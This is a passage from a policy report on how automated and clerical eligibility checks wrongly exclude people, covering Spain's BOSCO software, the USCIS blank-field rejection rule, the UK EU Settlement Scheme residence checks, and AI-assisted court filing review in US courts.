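Every error that Civio has described was found without the source code. After the Council's order, the ministry gave Civio a "functional analysis" of what the program does and how, and a set of test cases that lists the situations an applicant can be in and the answer BOSCO should give in each. Someone who knows the regulations can compare them with these documents and notice that a group of eligible people gets the wrong answer or is missing. The Council ordered the documents' release about five months after Civio's first request, whereas the dispute over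 the code took seven years.

The documents cannot show whether the program does what they describe. For example, they might correctly state that a household qualifies if its income is at or below the limit, while the program accepts only incomes below it. The program would then refuse a household exactly at the limit, and nobody could explain the refusal from the documents.

Test cases also cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Suppose an applicant might qualify through income, a pension or family size, and the databases can confirm, rule out or leave open each one. That makes 27 combinations, not counting the consent step. With a working copy of the code, Civio could run all 27 with made-up applicants and compare the results with the law, without seeing anyone's personal data. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* presents searching for further errors in this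 way as the main purpose of getting the code.

Even perfect code will refuse an eligible person if the tax agency has an old income figure or the electricity company mistypes their identity number. To find those errors, someone has to compare individual refusals with the facts, for example by checking a sample. The case records are also the only way to find out how many widows and large families BOSCO wrongly refused. They contain sensitive personal data, so the ministry has a much better reason to withhold them from outsiders than it had for withholding the code. But if the ministry kept the records, it could run a corrected version of BOSCO on the old refusals and write to everyone who should have had the discount.

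## Immigration form checks in the United States and the United Kingdom

Civio had to work out BOSCO's errors from documents about the program. American immigration lawyers had more direct evidence when US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) began rejecting forms for blank fields in 2019, because the agency returned the forms with the reason attached. Staff checked the forms without AI, but an automated completeness check could do the same task. The United Kingdom fully opened a different kind of system that year. Its software, also not AI, checked applicants against tax and benefit records and could confirm that they lived in the country, but it could not refuse them.

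### The rule against blank fields

People who fear persecution use Form I-589 to apply for asylum in the United States. Victims of serious crimes who help the police use Form I-918 to petition for a U visa, which can also cover close relatives. The Northwest Immigrant Rights Project's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2020), filed by lawyers for rejected applicants, states that for at least twenty years U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) had rejected forms at intake only if a page, signature or fee was missing. If an officer needed more information later, USCIS asked for it and the application kept its original filing date.

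USCIS dropped this practice for asylum applications on 7 October 2019 and for U visa petitions on 30 December. After that, staff rejected a form if they found a blank, even in the field for a middle name the applicant didn't have. The CIS Ombudsman, which helps people who have problems with USCIS and is part of the same government department, advised applicants in its *Ombudsman Alert* (2020) to fill in every field, "even if the field is optional".

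That advice conflicted with USCIS's own instructions for U visa petitioners to leave certain fields empty. The Northwest Immigrant Rights Project's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2020) describes petitions that USCIS rejected because they had "N/A" in a field that should have been empty, and others because the same field was empty. Staff also rejected forms for using "none" instead of "N/A", although the notice on USCIS's website had listed both as acceptable.

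The rule's scope is less clear. USCIS announced it in March 2020 for the form that trafficking victims use, according to a second alert from that month, the CIS Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Alert* (2020). The complaint lists two more forms, used by groups such as widows and abused spouses. But according to the later settlement, the rule applied only to the asylum and U visa forms. USCIS may have announced a wider rule than it enforced. The official counts cover only the asylum and U visa forms.

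### Who applied the rule

The Northwest Immigrant Rights Project's *Settlement Agreement* (2021), to which USCIS was a party, defines the policy as one that "required its personnel to reject" forms with blanks. Applicants mailed paper forms to USCIS, where screening staff followed internal procedures that listed which empty fields to look for. The court papers do not mention any software that made these decisions.

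The staff also made mistakes in applying the rule. *USCIS Accountability* (Hardy, 2020) analysed 189 rejected asylum applications for the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), using cases reported by lawyers rather than a random sample. The fields most often left blank included the applicant's name in their native alphabet, their middle name and their travel document number. But staff also claimed that photos and supplementary pages were missing when the applicant had attached them. One office objected to a signature in blue ink. Another rejected a form written in pencil, although the immigration authorities had not given the applicant any ink.

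Akhilesh Vangala, a student from India, was the victim of an armed robbery. His lawyer filled in every field of his U visa petition, but USCIS rejected it in May 2020, saying that some boxes lacked "N/A". The lawyer sent the same petition again in July, and USCIS accepted it.

Good software would probably have accepted Vangala's petition the first time. It would also have rejected every form that actually broke the rule, including any that a sensible clerk might have let through. Automation could therefore have reduced the staff's mistakes without reducing the harm from the rule. The kind of visa completeness checker that the European Commission's draft would exempt could have the same problem if the office gave it a bad rule.

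### How many forms USCIS rejected

USCIS identified 43,501 asylum applications and 17,000 U visa petitions that it "may have" rejected under the rule before it stopped on 22 December 2020. That is nearly 100 asylum applications a day. According to the settlement, there could be more that USCIS was unable to identify. These figures count submissions, so the number of people could be higher, because one application can cover a whole family, or lower, because USCIS rejected at least one person's application three times.

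On 13 January 2020, USCIS staff reviewed 234 U visa forms and accepted one. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that sued for the agency's internal records, reports in *Cleary Obtains FOIA Records Revealing USCIS Rushed to Impose New Barriers* (2020) that USCIS had rejected about 98% of U visa petitions by 17 January. The weekly rejection rate stayed above 50% until mid-March and was still as high as 37.4% in July.

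None of these figures directly measures how many of the rejected applications were valid. However, having no middle name has no bearing on whether someone was the victim of a crime. If blanks are unrelated to eligibility, the check rejects valid and invalid petitions at the same rate, so the wrongful exclusion rate equals the overall rejection rate. On that assumption, the wrongful exclusion rate was over 99% on 13 January and about 37% in July.

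The wrong-rejection share, meaning the share of rejected petitions that were valid, would be a different number. If 80% of all U visa petitions were valid (an invented figure), then about 80% of the rejected ones would be valid too, both in January and in July. This assumes that the check rejects valid and weak petitions at the same rate, which could be somewhat off, since people with weak cases might also fill in forms less carefully. But if most petitions are valid, a check that rejects almost all of them can't be rejecting mainly weak ones.

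### What a lost filing date cost

A rejected form does not keep its filing date, so legally the applicant has not yet applied. USCIS often took a month or more to return a rejected form, and when applicants refiled, it refused requests to honour the original date.

This mattered most for asylum, because people must normally apply within a year of arriving. Kenny Castaneda Penate entered the United States from El Salvador with her two daughters on 14 July 2019. She applied on 9 July 2020, five days before the deadline. Her lawyer gave her passport number but left the field for another travel document empty because she had none. USCIS rejected the form on 14 July, and her second application arrived on 5 August. Because the deadline had passed, she could get asylum only if she qualified for an exception.

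She was not the only one. In a survey of immigration lawyers, at least 25.6% of respondents said the rule had caused clients to miss the deadline. This figure is a share of lawyers, so it doesn't show what share of applicants missed it.

Children could lose protection by turning 21 before USCIS accepted the forms. A woman from Guatemala, identified in court papers as I.S.A., petitioned for a U visa after surviving a violent crime and included her two sons. USCIS received the forms on 30 December 2019, the day it announced the rule for U visas. It rejected them a month later over fields such as her middle name. By then her elder son had turned 21, so he could no longer get status through her petition and faced deportation.

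Rejections also harmed applicants by delaying their cases. Asylum seekers can apply for a work permit only after their application has been pending for a set period, so a rejection delayed their first legal wages. One lawyer described a client who could not work and relied on a charity for food for herself and her two-year-old daughter. U visa petitioners must file a certificate issued by the police or another authority less than six months earlier. If the certificate expired before they refiled, they had to request a new one, which the authority could refuse. Rejected petitioners also lost their place in a long queue. USCIS can grant only 10,000 U visas a year to victims and had more than 153,000 petitions pending by spring 2020.

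### The agency's reasons

USCIS published very little to justify the rule. The plaintiffs complained that the agency had never explained its reasoning, although in its notice about the trafficking form it mentioned reducing the need to ask applicants for missing information.

There is a reasonable case for asking people to answer every question on a form, because a blank can mean that the answer is "none", that the applicant doesn't know, or that she overlooked the question. If the question is about earlier arrests or other family members, an officer needs to know which. The asylum instructions already told applicants to answer every question and warned that USCIS might return an incomplete form.

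This case supports asking for the missing answer, but it does not explain why USCIS had to take away the filing date, especially when its regulations already let it request more evidence while the application stayed open. It is also hard to see what officers gained from "N/A" in the box for a middle name. By July 2020 more petitioners had learned to write it, but this gave USCIS no new information about whether they qualified.

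### The Vangala lawsuit

Lawyers noticed the problem quickly because they could compare their clients' rejection notices. They sent USCIS examples, and in August 2020 a coalition of 146 organisations asked it to withdraw the rule. The coalition had received no answer by November. Unlike most wrongful exclusions, these were visible to the agency, and they continued for more than a year. Applicants without a lawyer would have been less visible, and were less likely to understand what had gone wrong.

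On 19 November 2020, Vangala, Castaneda and I.S.A. sued on behalf of everyone affected. They argued that USCIS had adopted the rule without giving reasons or consulting the public, and that the rule contradicted the agency's own regulations. USCIS suspended the rule about a month later. It settled the case without admitting liability, and a federal court approved the settlement on 20 July 2021, as the Northwest Immigrant Rights Project's *District Court Approves Settlement in Lawsuit Challenging Immigration Agency's Unlawful Rejection* (2021) announced.

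The settlement restored applicants' original filing dates. USCIS agreed to treat children as the age they were on that date and to accept most police certificates that had since expired. The agency had 90 days to write to everyone it could identify. Applicants had a year from the start of the settlement to resubmit the form or, if USCIS had already accepted a second application, to ask the agency to correct its filing date.

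This was a good remedy for people who received the letter and replied. But someone who had given up in 2019 and moved house might never have heard about it, and a new date could not replace months of lost wages. The correction also required applicants to complete another procedure with a deadline.

USCIS promised not to bring the rule back for three years, a period that ended in July 2024. It kept the right to adopt other rejection policies.

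### American intake rules in 2026

USCIS's August 2026 policy does not revive the blank-field rule, but it weakens the main alternative, which is to ask applicants for missing evidence. Officers were previously instructed to ask, but they may now deny an application that lacks required evidence without doing so. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces new evidentiary policy to reduce frivolous immigration benefits*, university teachers, unions and immigrants' rights groups challenged the change in court on 5 October.

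Fredrikson, a law firm, quotes the agency's explanation that its instructions already list all the required evidence and that the old policy let frivolous or substantially incomplete filings slow its work. This argument is stronger than the one for "N/A", because a missing document may be essential to the case. But it applies equally to an applicant who never had the document and one who forgot to enclose it.

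Losing a filing date has also become more dangerous for asylum applicants. Until July 2026, USCIS offered them an interview before sending their cases to immigration court. Under USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), an officer can now send a case to court based on the written application alone, for reasons that include a missed one-year deadline. USCIS estimates that this could affect about 132,000 new applicants a year, counting everyone it might refer because of a legal bar or as a matter of discretion.

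Someone in Castaneda's position could once have explained at the interview that she had applied on time and that USCIS had returned her form. Now she may have to explain this to a judge, in a proceeding that could end in deportation. USCIS concedes that it may refer some applications it would have granted, but expects this to be rare because an officer still reads the file and can offer an interview. That safeguard works only if the file contains the rejection notice or other evidence of the first application.

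### The British residence check

After Brexit, citizens of the EU, Switzerland and a few other European countries who lived in the UK needed a new immigration status. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, created the EU Settlement Scheme for this purpose. The scheme offers permanent settled status to people who have lived in the UK for long enough, normally five years, and temporary pre-settled status to those who have not.

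Many applicants could prove their residence without sending any documents. According to the Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme* guidance, an applicant can enter her National Insurance number, which identifies her in the tax and benefits systems. The software then checks seven tax years of records, up to the date of the application, for evidence of residence in each month. The applicant sees the result at once. If there are gaps, the system lists the periods she still has to prove, and she can upload documents for those periods only.

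The check can miss a resident for several reasons. An employer may have spelled her name differently or never registered her for tax. She may be self-employed, with no tax return yet for the current year, or her partner may have made the benefit claim for both of them. The Home Office won't tell her which of these happened, because it fears the information could help identity thieves.

### Whether the check could refuse anyone

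The Home Office says it will not refuse an application "solely based on this automated check". During the pilot phase, it told Parliament that decisions to grant status were not automated either, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Immigration* page. The software confirmed facts about residence and identity, and officials made the decision. Automated grants began only in 2025.

The residence check was therefore pass-only in the most important sense, since a failed match could not end an application. The applicant still had to find documents for an official to consider. Applicants could also end up with a lesser status than they qualified for. Suppose a woman had lived in Leeds for six years, but the records covered only the two years in which she had a job. The system would suggest pre-settled status, which is temporary. If she accepted it, perhaps because she trusted the computer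 or couldn't find old papers, she would miss out on the permanent status she qualified for, and her file would show a successful application.

The Home Office says that most people who give a National Insurance number need no further evidence, but it has not said how many eligible people the check missed. When asked in Parliament how many people had received each status only after sending more evidence of residence, it replied that it could produce the data only at "disproportionate cost", according to Parallel Parliament. Even that figure would have left out people like the woman in Leeds, who never sent more evidence.

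The Home Office's best argument is convenience. Its *Response to the Independent Monitoring Authority for the Citizens' Rights Agreements report* says that a decision generally takes up to a month if officials need nothing more, but may take three months if they have to ask for evidence. A successful match could save an applicant two months and a search for old documents. By 31 March 2026 the Home Office had concluded 8.8 million of the 8.9 million applications it had received, although "concluded" includes refusals. A paper-only process would have required documents from everyone, including the majority whose records were good enough.

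### Who was less likely to pass

Women were more likely to fail the check because of the records the Home Office chose. ILPA, an association of immigration lawyers, pointed out in its *Briefing on issues with the automated residency checks for Chi Onwurah MP* that the software did not use child benefit or tax credit records, even though women are more likely to receive these benefits. The tax authority held these records and was already part of the check, so ILPA saw no principled reason to leave them out.

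The Home Office knew about the problem. Its *Policy equality statement* (2020) examined whether the scheme complied with equality law. According to an article carried by World News, the Home Office admitted in the statement that the omission "could put women at a particular disadvantage", but considered this justified.

Juverdeanu (2026) argues in *The Legacy of EU Citizenship Status in the EU Settlement Scheme* that the disadvantage falls most heavily on poorer migrant women in irregular work. They are more likely to interrupt full-time jobs to care for someone, and the check looks for a continuous employment record. The argument is consistent with how the software works, but it doesn't establish how many of these women failed to get the right status.

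For most of them, failing the check probably meant spending an afternoon looking for documents. That is unfair, but much less serious than losing the right to stay. The harm is greater for someone who has neither records nor documents. ILPA expected this to affect victims of domestic abuse and trafficking in particular, since they often cannot prove their residence on paper. A pass-only check protects people who fail it only if they can get through the manual route that follows.

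Official inspectors recognised part of this problem. ICIBI's *A further inspection of the EU Settlement Scheme*, covering July 2020 to March 2021, recommended that the Home Office make better use of data on vulnerability and on characteristics such as sex and disability, and that it give helpline staff the power to resolve queries about applications. According to ICIBI's publication page, the Home Office accepted five of the seven recommendations in full and one in part. ICIBI's first report, *An inspection of the EU Settlement Scheme*, had examined how the Home Office interpreted its figures from the trial phase but had not tested their accuracy.

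### Automatic upgrades since 2025

At the end of 2025, an estimated 1.4 million people still had pre-settled status. Many would eventually qualify for settled status, but some would forget to apply or not know they had to. The Home Office began extending pre-settled status automatically in September 2023. In 2025 it also began searching tax and benefit records for people who now qualified for settled status, and upgrading them without an application.

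The Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS) status automation update* (2026) reports 87,000 automatic upgrades by the end of 2025. *Automatic upgrades to settled status*, by the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, puts the total at 115,770 by 30 June 2026. That is a small number beside 1.4 million, but people the software misses can still apply in the usual way, and the Home Office extends their pre-settled status by five years in the meantime.

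For a while the software was stricter than the law. The government had simplified the residence rule so that someone could qualify with any 30 months in the UK out of the last 60, but the3million reports that until April 2026 the software still checked for at least six months of residence in every twelve. Suppose a man works in Manchester for three years and then spends two years in Spain. With 36 months out of 60, he meets the simplified rule, but the old test would have failed him because of his two years abroad.

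BOSCO had a similar fault, but it left people without their discount. In Britain, the error delayed applicants' move to a better immigration status, and they kept their existing status in the meantime.

Some groups cannot get the automatic upgrade, including children, family members from outside Europe, and relatives who joined someone later. In a 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, the Home Office announced plans for caseworkers to handle some of these cases, but in April 2026 the groups were still listed as having to apply themselves. The3million therefore advises everyone who qualifies to apply rather than wait for the software.

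### Reviews that can end a person's status

On 9 April 2026 the Home Office began using data to take status away as well. If tax and benefit records don't show that someone with pre-settled status qualifies for settled status, the system can then check Home Office travel data for long absences. The department is starting with people who appear to have been abroad for the last five years. It argues that only people who meet the conditions should hold the status, and that this protects public services and confidence in the scheme.

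A failed data match can now start a process that ends in a loss, so the system is no longer simply pass-only. A person still makes the decision. In a letter to the3million in March, the Home Office (2026) said that a caseworker would "always" consider a flagged case before sending a notice. The caseworker can also upgrade the person's status or leave it unchanged. Anyone who gets a notice can send evidence, the Home Office must consider whether removal would be proportionate, and there is a right of appeal.

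These safeguards are considerably better than those for an American whose form was returned because a box was blank, but their weakness is that they depend on the resident replying. The Home Office contacts people through the email address and phone number on their immigration account, and some of those details will be years old. If a resident with few records never sees the message, the caseworker may have only the faulty data to use.

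The notice also calls for more evidence than necessary. In a further letter from June, the Home Office (2026) said it was requesting evidence for a full five-year period and promised to name the specific period in future notices once the new process was established. The original residence check already told applicants immediately which months were missing.

The3million asked whether the software ignores records of unconfirmed journeys. If it doesn't, a booked flight that the passenger never took could look like a departure. The IMA, the independent body that monitors these rights, raised concerns that included the reliability of border data, and the Home Office gave assurances, according to the IMA's *What the possible removal of Pre‑Settled Status means for EU Citizens* (2026). EIN's *Home Office to remove EUSS pre-settled status from individuals* reports that the IMA has also warned that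 the guidance does not make clear how caseworkers will reach individual decisions.

The British tax authority recently used Home Office travel data to look for parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. Briefly's *Home Office starts crackdown on EU citizens' post-Brexit rights*, a news digest, reports that nearly 20,000 parents lost the benefit because the data was inaccurate. The digest does not mention AI. If the data shows that a resident left the country but not that she returned, she looks absent, and even a careful caseworker can't tell from that record alone that it is wrong.

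### What a missed valid case costs

A false negative is a valid case that the check fails to recognise. Its cost depends heavily on what the office does next.

| Check | What happens after a false negative | What the person keeps | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US blank-field rule | USCIS returns the form | no filing date | asylum, a child's eligibility, months of work |
| UK residence check | the system asks for documents | an open application | up to two months, or permanent status if she accepts less |
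| UK automatic upgrade | the Home Office extends her status | pre-settled status | time until she applies or the software finds her |
| UK review for removal | a caseworker may ask for evidence | pre-settled status until a decision | her status, subject to appeal |

A check with more false negatives can therefore do less lasting harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the UK residence check fails to confirm 200 of 1,000 eligible applicants, and 2% of those 200, or four people, give up or accept the wrong status. Suppose also that an American office rejects 50 of 1,000 valid asylum applications over blank fields, and 10% of those 50, or five people, miss the deadline as a result. The American check does lasting harm to more people, although its error rate is a quarter of the UK check's. A different drop-out rate could reverse the result, so a regulator would need to know both the error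 rate and what happened to people afterwards.

USCIS could have kept requiring complete forms and still avoided most of the damage by recording the date each form arrived and giving applicants a few weeks to fill in the blanks. Castaneda would have met her deadline, I.S.A.'s son would have stayed on his mother's petition, and the officers would have got the same answers.

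## Electronic filing and automated clerk review in courts

Some American courts now keep the original filing date when someone corrects a rejected electronic document, which USCIS could also have done. They started doing this after clerks rejected filings over small errors and the filers lost their cases. Several courts now use software, some of it AI, for part of the clerk's review.

### What happens to an electronic filing

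Illinois has required electronic filing in almost all civil cases since 2018. Chavan (2022) describes the process in *Improving the E-Filing Experience for Self-Represented Litigants in Illinois*. The filer uploads a document through an approved website, chooses a code for the type of document, and pays any fee. The website sends the document to a statewide system run by Tyler Technologies, which forwards it to the court. A clerk reviews it and either accepts it or rejects it with instructions. Some courts also have a correction queue, where a faulty document waits while the filer fixes it.

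Texas courts process more than 9.4 million "envelopes" (batches of documents filed together) a year. According to Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a presentation to the Texas Judicial Council, a clerk spends an average of 2.15 minutes on each envelope. That adds up to full-time work for 161 people, which helps explain why courts want to automate it.

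A rejected document does not count as filed, and most claims have a limitation period, a deadline for bringing them to court. If that deadline passes while the document is in the clerk's queue and the clerk then rejects it, the other side can get the case dismissed, no matter how strong it is. Appeal deadlines can be even stricter, because a court may have no power to hear a late appeal.

### Four rejected filings

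In Iowa, a law firm submitted Blake Jacobs's petition against the state transportation department on the last day allowed. The clerk's office returned it the next morning because the electronic cover sheet lacked his address and did not call the case a "civil-administrative appeal". The firm quickly fixed the cover sheet, but the trial court dismissed the petition as one day late. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Blake James Jacobs v. Iowa Department of Transportation, Motor Vehicle Division* (2016). According to Justia's summary, *Jacobs v. Iowa Department of Transportation* (2016), the court held that a corrected filing can "relate back" to the date of the first attempt if the filer meets certain conditions.

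A plaintiff named Carlson did not meet them. She first tried to file a personal injury claim on 3 January, but the clerk rejected it because it lacked personal identification details. The clerk accepted her corrected petition one day after the two-year limitation period ended. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) questioned whether she had resubmitted promptly and noted that a statute required the missing details. The Iowa Supreme Court also ruled against her, stressing that the clerk had returned Jacobs's petition after the deadline (Justia, *Carlson v. Second Succession, LLC*). This suggests that Iowa courts are less forgiving when a filer still has time to fix the error.

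Midpage's *Castleton v. Storage Concepts, Inc* reports that on 12 April 2021, Castleton's lawyer submitted a motion asking an Illinois court to reconsider a judgment, but did not pay the $75 fee. The clerk rejected the motion the next day. The lawyer resubmitted it with the fee that same day, but by then it was late. A late motion does not extend the time for an appeal, so Castleton lost the appeal as well. The European Commission's draft guidelines place AI that verifies court fees outside the high-risk use.

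The fourth filer, Waukegan Hospitality Group, may have done nothing wrong. It had sued to evict a sports bar and lost at trial. By its own account, it submitted a notice of appeal on the last day, 1 April 2021, and the clerk rejected it on 6 April because there "should not be any attachments". The company resubmitted it that day. It argued that the clerk's instruction to combine everything into one document contradicted a local rule against doing so. The Illinois Supreme Court wrote in *Waukegan Hospitality Group, LLC v. Stretch's Sports Bar & Grill Corp* (2024) that, if this was true, a more compelling excuse would be hard to find. But the company lost the appeal because it had never asked a court to excuse the delay and its evidence was not in the official record.

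Clerks, not AI, rejected all four documents. It is also uncertain whether the rejections were wrongful exclusions, because that depends on whether the claims were valid. Waukegan Hospitality had already lost at trial and might have lost again on appeal, and Carlson never got a decision on the merits.

### Rules that keep the original date

Illinois used to require late filers to show "good cause" for relief after a rejection. The Illinois State Bar Association (2025) calls some of the resulting appeal decisions harsh. The state's supreme court changed the rule in May 2025, and a broader reform took effect in Florida that July.

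| State | Which rejections the rule covers | How long the filer has | What the filer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, since 2016 | those for minor errors, if the clerk returned the document after the deadline | must act "promptly" | resubmit, and persuade the court if the other side objects |
| Illinois, since May 2025 | those that make a document late | five court days | correct the document and file a motion, which the court must grant |
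| Florida, since July 2025 | those on seven permitted grounds | 30 days from the notice | file a corrected document |

Illinois Courts' *Illinois Supreme Court amends rule on rejected filings* (2025) explains that "good cause" had been the problem. Under the new text, as the Illinois Supreme Court published it in June 2025, the motion must state when the filer submitted the document, when the clerk rejected it and why. If the clerk had no permitted reason, the filer can send the same document again unchanged. (The court amended the rule again in May 2026, so some details may now differ.)

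The Illinois reform would have saved Waukegan Hospitality only if the company had filed a motion, which it failed to do. Florida's approach is better for a filer like this because resubmitting a corrected document is enough to keep the original filing date. People tend to resubmit a rejected document anyway, but a person without a lawyer may not know that Illinois also requires a motion.

Florida also limits what clerks can stop. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2025), an order that rewrote the state's filing rules, a clerk must put a document in the official file unless:

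- it lacks a correct case number and the clerk cannot easily identify the right one;
- its case title is missing or wrong;
- it combines several documents in one;
- it splits one document into several;
- it is a proposed order, except in special circumstances;
- it is illegible, corrupt or blank;
- a court order bars it, or the clerk's computer system cannot take it.

The clerk must immediately tell the filer the reason, and the filer can ask a judge to review it. If a document has some other fault, the clerk can note it but must still accept the document, which a judge can strike later. The errors on Jacobs's cover sheet would probably not have stopped his petition.

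Some clerks are unhappy about this. Collier County Clerk's *The End of the Safety Net* warns that errors clerks used to catch will now go into the official record. Child support cases could stall because a form lacks a Social Security number, and someone who files in the wrong county will have to pay a second, non-refundable fee. These problems are real, and a prompt rejection well before a deadline can help the filer. But a clerk could warn filers about such mistakes without refusing the document.

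Illinois has kept more room for rejection. Since September 2024, its clerks may reject documents only for reasons on a published statewide list, but the list includes a catch-all, "Rejection by clerk". In the comments on *Illinois Supreme Court Amends Rejection Standards for Circuit and Reviewing Courts* (Niemann, 2024), one lawyer complained that the catch-all completely undercut the reform. A member of the advisory board that proposed the list replied that it would not have been adopted without the catch-all, and that statistics might later show whether clerks were overusing the option. Another lawyer objected that no rule required clerks to reject documents quickly, and preferred the federal rule, which requires clerks to file documents despite technical defects.

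### How many filings clerks reject, and whose

Eugene Doherty, the judge who chairs that advisory board, said in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Illinois Supreme Court Amends Rule on Rejected Filings* that clerks reject only about 5% of filings, but that a rejection can affect people's rights when timing matters. File & ServeXpress, an electronic filing company, found an average rejection rate of 3.7%.

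These rates are per document, and a lawsuit can involve many documents. Among cases with ten filings, each with an independent 5% chance of rejection, about 40% would have at least one rejection. Most of those rejections would only cause a delay. Neither figure measures how many rejections came too close to a deadline to fix, or how many filers gave up.

The reasons are also hard to count. Before Florida's reform, clerks could write their own explanations, which produced thousands of different ones, according to the Orange County Clerk's *Know Before You File*. In Illinois, Chavan interviewed five "navigators", who help people without lawyers use the courts. They named the filing code as a major problem, and one estimated that 70 to 80% of the people they helped had chosen the wrong code. Other filers uploaded photographs instead of PDFs or attached the instructions to the form. Courts also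 differed on whether they wanted one PDF or several.

A lawyer's office can learn these habits, but someone who files only once has to guess. Rejection can also be expensive. One navigator cited a $334 filing fee that took two weeks to be refunded after a rejection, so anyone who refiled sooner had to pay twice. One woman was out nearly $1,000 after three rejections. The court then rejected her fourth attempt, made with the navigator's help over Zoom, and the navigator finally filed the papers for her.

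None of this evidence gives a rejection rate for people without lawyers to compare with the rate for lawyers. Illinois surveyed people without lawyers, and 57% of those who responded found electronic filing difficult or very difficult. But the state sent the survey only to people who had submitted something, so it missed people who gave up before submitting anything. At one courthouse, visitors had to confirm their email address before they could file, but they could not bring their phones inside. The navigator sent them back to the car park to confirm it, and some never returned. They had filed nothing for a clerk to reject, so they would not appear in the rejection figures either.

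Federal figures would also miss some people without lawyers. Reagan (2025) found in *United States District Courts' Local Rules and Procedures on Electronic Filing* that 29 of the 94 federal district courts generally do not let them file electronically. The National Center for State Courts' *A roadmap for more accessible efiling* recommends that courts collect data on who uses their systems. If courts also recorded whether each filer had a lawyer, whether a rejected filer filed again and whether a deadline had passed in between, they could begin to measure the harm.

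### Software that reviews filings

Florida courts were early to automate this work. In 2017 Okaloosa County was testing a "Clerk Bot" from CSI. It used robotic process automation, software that repeats a clerk's on-screen steps and does not have to involve AI. In early tests the bot took about two minutes to do what took a person seven, according to Court Technology Bulletin (2017). CSI promised that its robots would enter data "with zero mistakes".

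Tyler Technologies, which has since bought CSI, combines these robots with AI that reads documents. Its 2024 presentation says Palm Beach County, Florida, processed over 40% of filings "hands off" and saved $1.9 million a year, but gives no error rate. By 2025 the county was also using AI to review applications from people seeking to be declared too poor to pay court costs, according to the Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025). The announcement does not specify whether the software can reject an application. If it can, an error might keep someone from filing a case.

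Tyler describes its system in Tarrant County, Texas, as a chain of five robots. The first detects new filings, and the second downloads and identifies each document. The third compares the document with the details the filer typed in. The fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing, and the fifth enters it in the court's own records. This design allows the software to stop a filing as well as pass it or refer it to a clerk.

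Charlotte County, Florida, uses CSI's software more cautiously. According to Smart Cities Connect, the AI extracts a filing's data if it finds nothing to correct, and sends doubtful filings to staff, who decide what to do. This is close to a pass-only check, like the original British residence check.

In the year to April 2024, Tarrant County's robots handled 31,113 filings in its county and probate courts and returned 448 of them, or 1.4%. That is well below the 5% in Illinois, but the robots handled less than a fifth of the two courts' filings, perhaps the easier ones. Tyler did not report how many of the 448 should have been returned.

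The best-known accuracy figure also comes from Texas. The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* says the software got about 60% of filings right at first and almost 95% after learning from each clerk's office, which it calls "better than human performance". The National Center, a non-profit organisation that advises state courts, based its case study on an interview with the Texas courts' director of information services. The study does not explain how the courts measured accuracy or give a figure for human accuracy. Tyler Technologies' *On the Docket* reports 85% accuracy for simple filings in an unnamed county.

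Even if the 95% accuracy figure is right, it doesn't show how many filings were wrongly excluded. If it applied to Tarrant County's 31,113 filings, the robots would have made about 1,556 errors. They returned only 448 documents, so at least 1,108 of the errors must have been of another kind, such as accepting a faulty document. The number of wrong returns could be anywhere from zero to 448, and would be about 22 if the robots were right about 95% of their returns. This uncertainty would remain even if every filing that met the court's rules contained a valid claim. A court could narrow the range in a few days by having a clerk reread all 448 returned documents.

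The courts' account is also unclear about how much people check the AI's decisions. The National Center for State Courts' *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) describes a staff member reviewing them, but says that staff spent less and less time on this as the software improved.

Automation has one clear advantage for filers, speed. Tyler says Tarrant County cut a 48-hour wait to minutes. If software had reviewed Waukegan Hospitality's notice that quickly, the company might have fixed it before midnight instead of learning of the problem five days later. The Texas courts have given up part of this advantage by running the software only during working hours, because staff found it stressful to arrive on Monday to a weekend's worth of approved filings. The courts could have let the software warn filers at night and held the approved documents until morning.

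Lake County, Illinois, where the Waukegan case began, was installing Tyler's software by April 2024. The software should not repeat the error the company complained of if it correctly applies the county's published rule. But if it is programmed with the clerk's mistaken version, it could reject every notice with an attachment, much as BOSCO repeated its errors across applications.

Use of these tools is still growing. Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control* reports that Fulton County, Georgia, has automated more than 66,000 envelopes, which cut the time to acceptance by 8 to 12%. The National Center's guide describes EVA, a newer chatbot that answers court staff's questions about procedure. EVA began with civil cases and now also covers criminal, probate, family and juvenile cases, and the court hopes to offer a version to the public. EVA does not accept or reject filings, but it exposed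 many outdated and inconsistent procedures, and correcting those could prevent some bad rejections.

### How court bodies rank the risk

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, run jointly by the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, publishes guidance on generative AI. Its *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) sets out four levels of risk. Retrieving data from routine court filings is "minimal risk" and needs only general supervision. Uses that may affect a person's rights are "high risk", and a human must make the final decision. The guidance rules out automated decisions about matters such as family relations, incarceration and housing.

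A later guide, the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025), puts assistance with "routine procedural filings" in the moderate tier because errors there might cause delays or minor inaccuracies but are "typically discoverable and rectifiable". This may refer to lawyers preparing filings rather than clerks reviewing them. It is true of most rejections, but not of those near a deadline. Castleton's lawyer discovered the missing fee within a day and paid it immediately, but this did not change the outcome.

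The guide defines high risk to include legal interpretation or application of law that could directly affect due process or the outcome of a case. Deciding that a notice of appeal breaks a filing rule arguably meets that definition. Software that rejected such a notice in an eviction case might even come close to violating the ban on automated decisions about housing, though that ban was probably intended for decisions on the merits. A court following the guide could put the same tool in any of three tiers.

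The National Center advises courts choosing a first AI project to avoid those that "directly impact litigants, attorneys, or the public" and to begin with internal work. Yet one of its case studies is the Texas system, which helps decide whether a document gets filed. A clerk may see this as internal paperwork, but it can determine whether the filer has a case. Thomson Reuters notes that the consortium treats risk as something that changes with use. This is sensible for a filing check, where the risk depends partly on whether the software can reject a document and partly on when the document is submitted.

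### Checks that advise but do not bind

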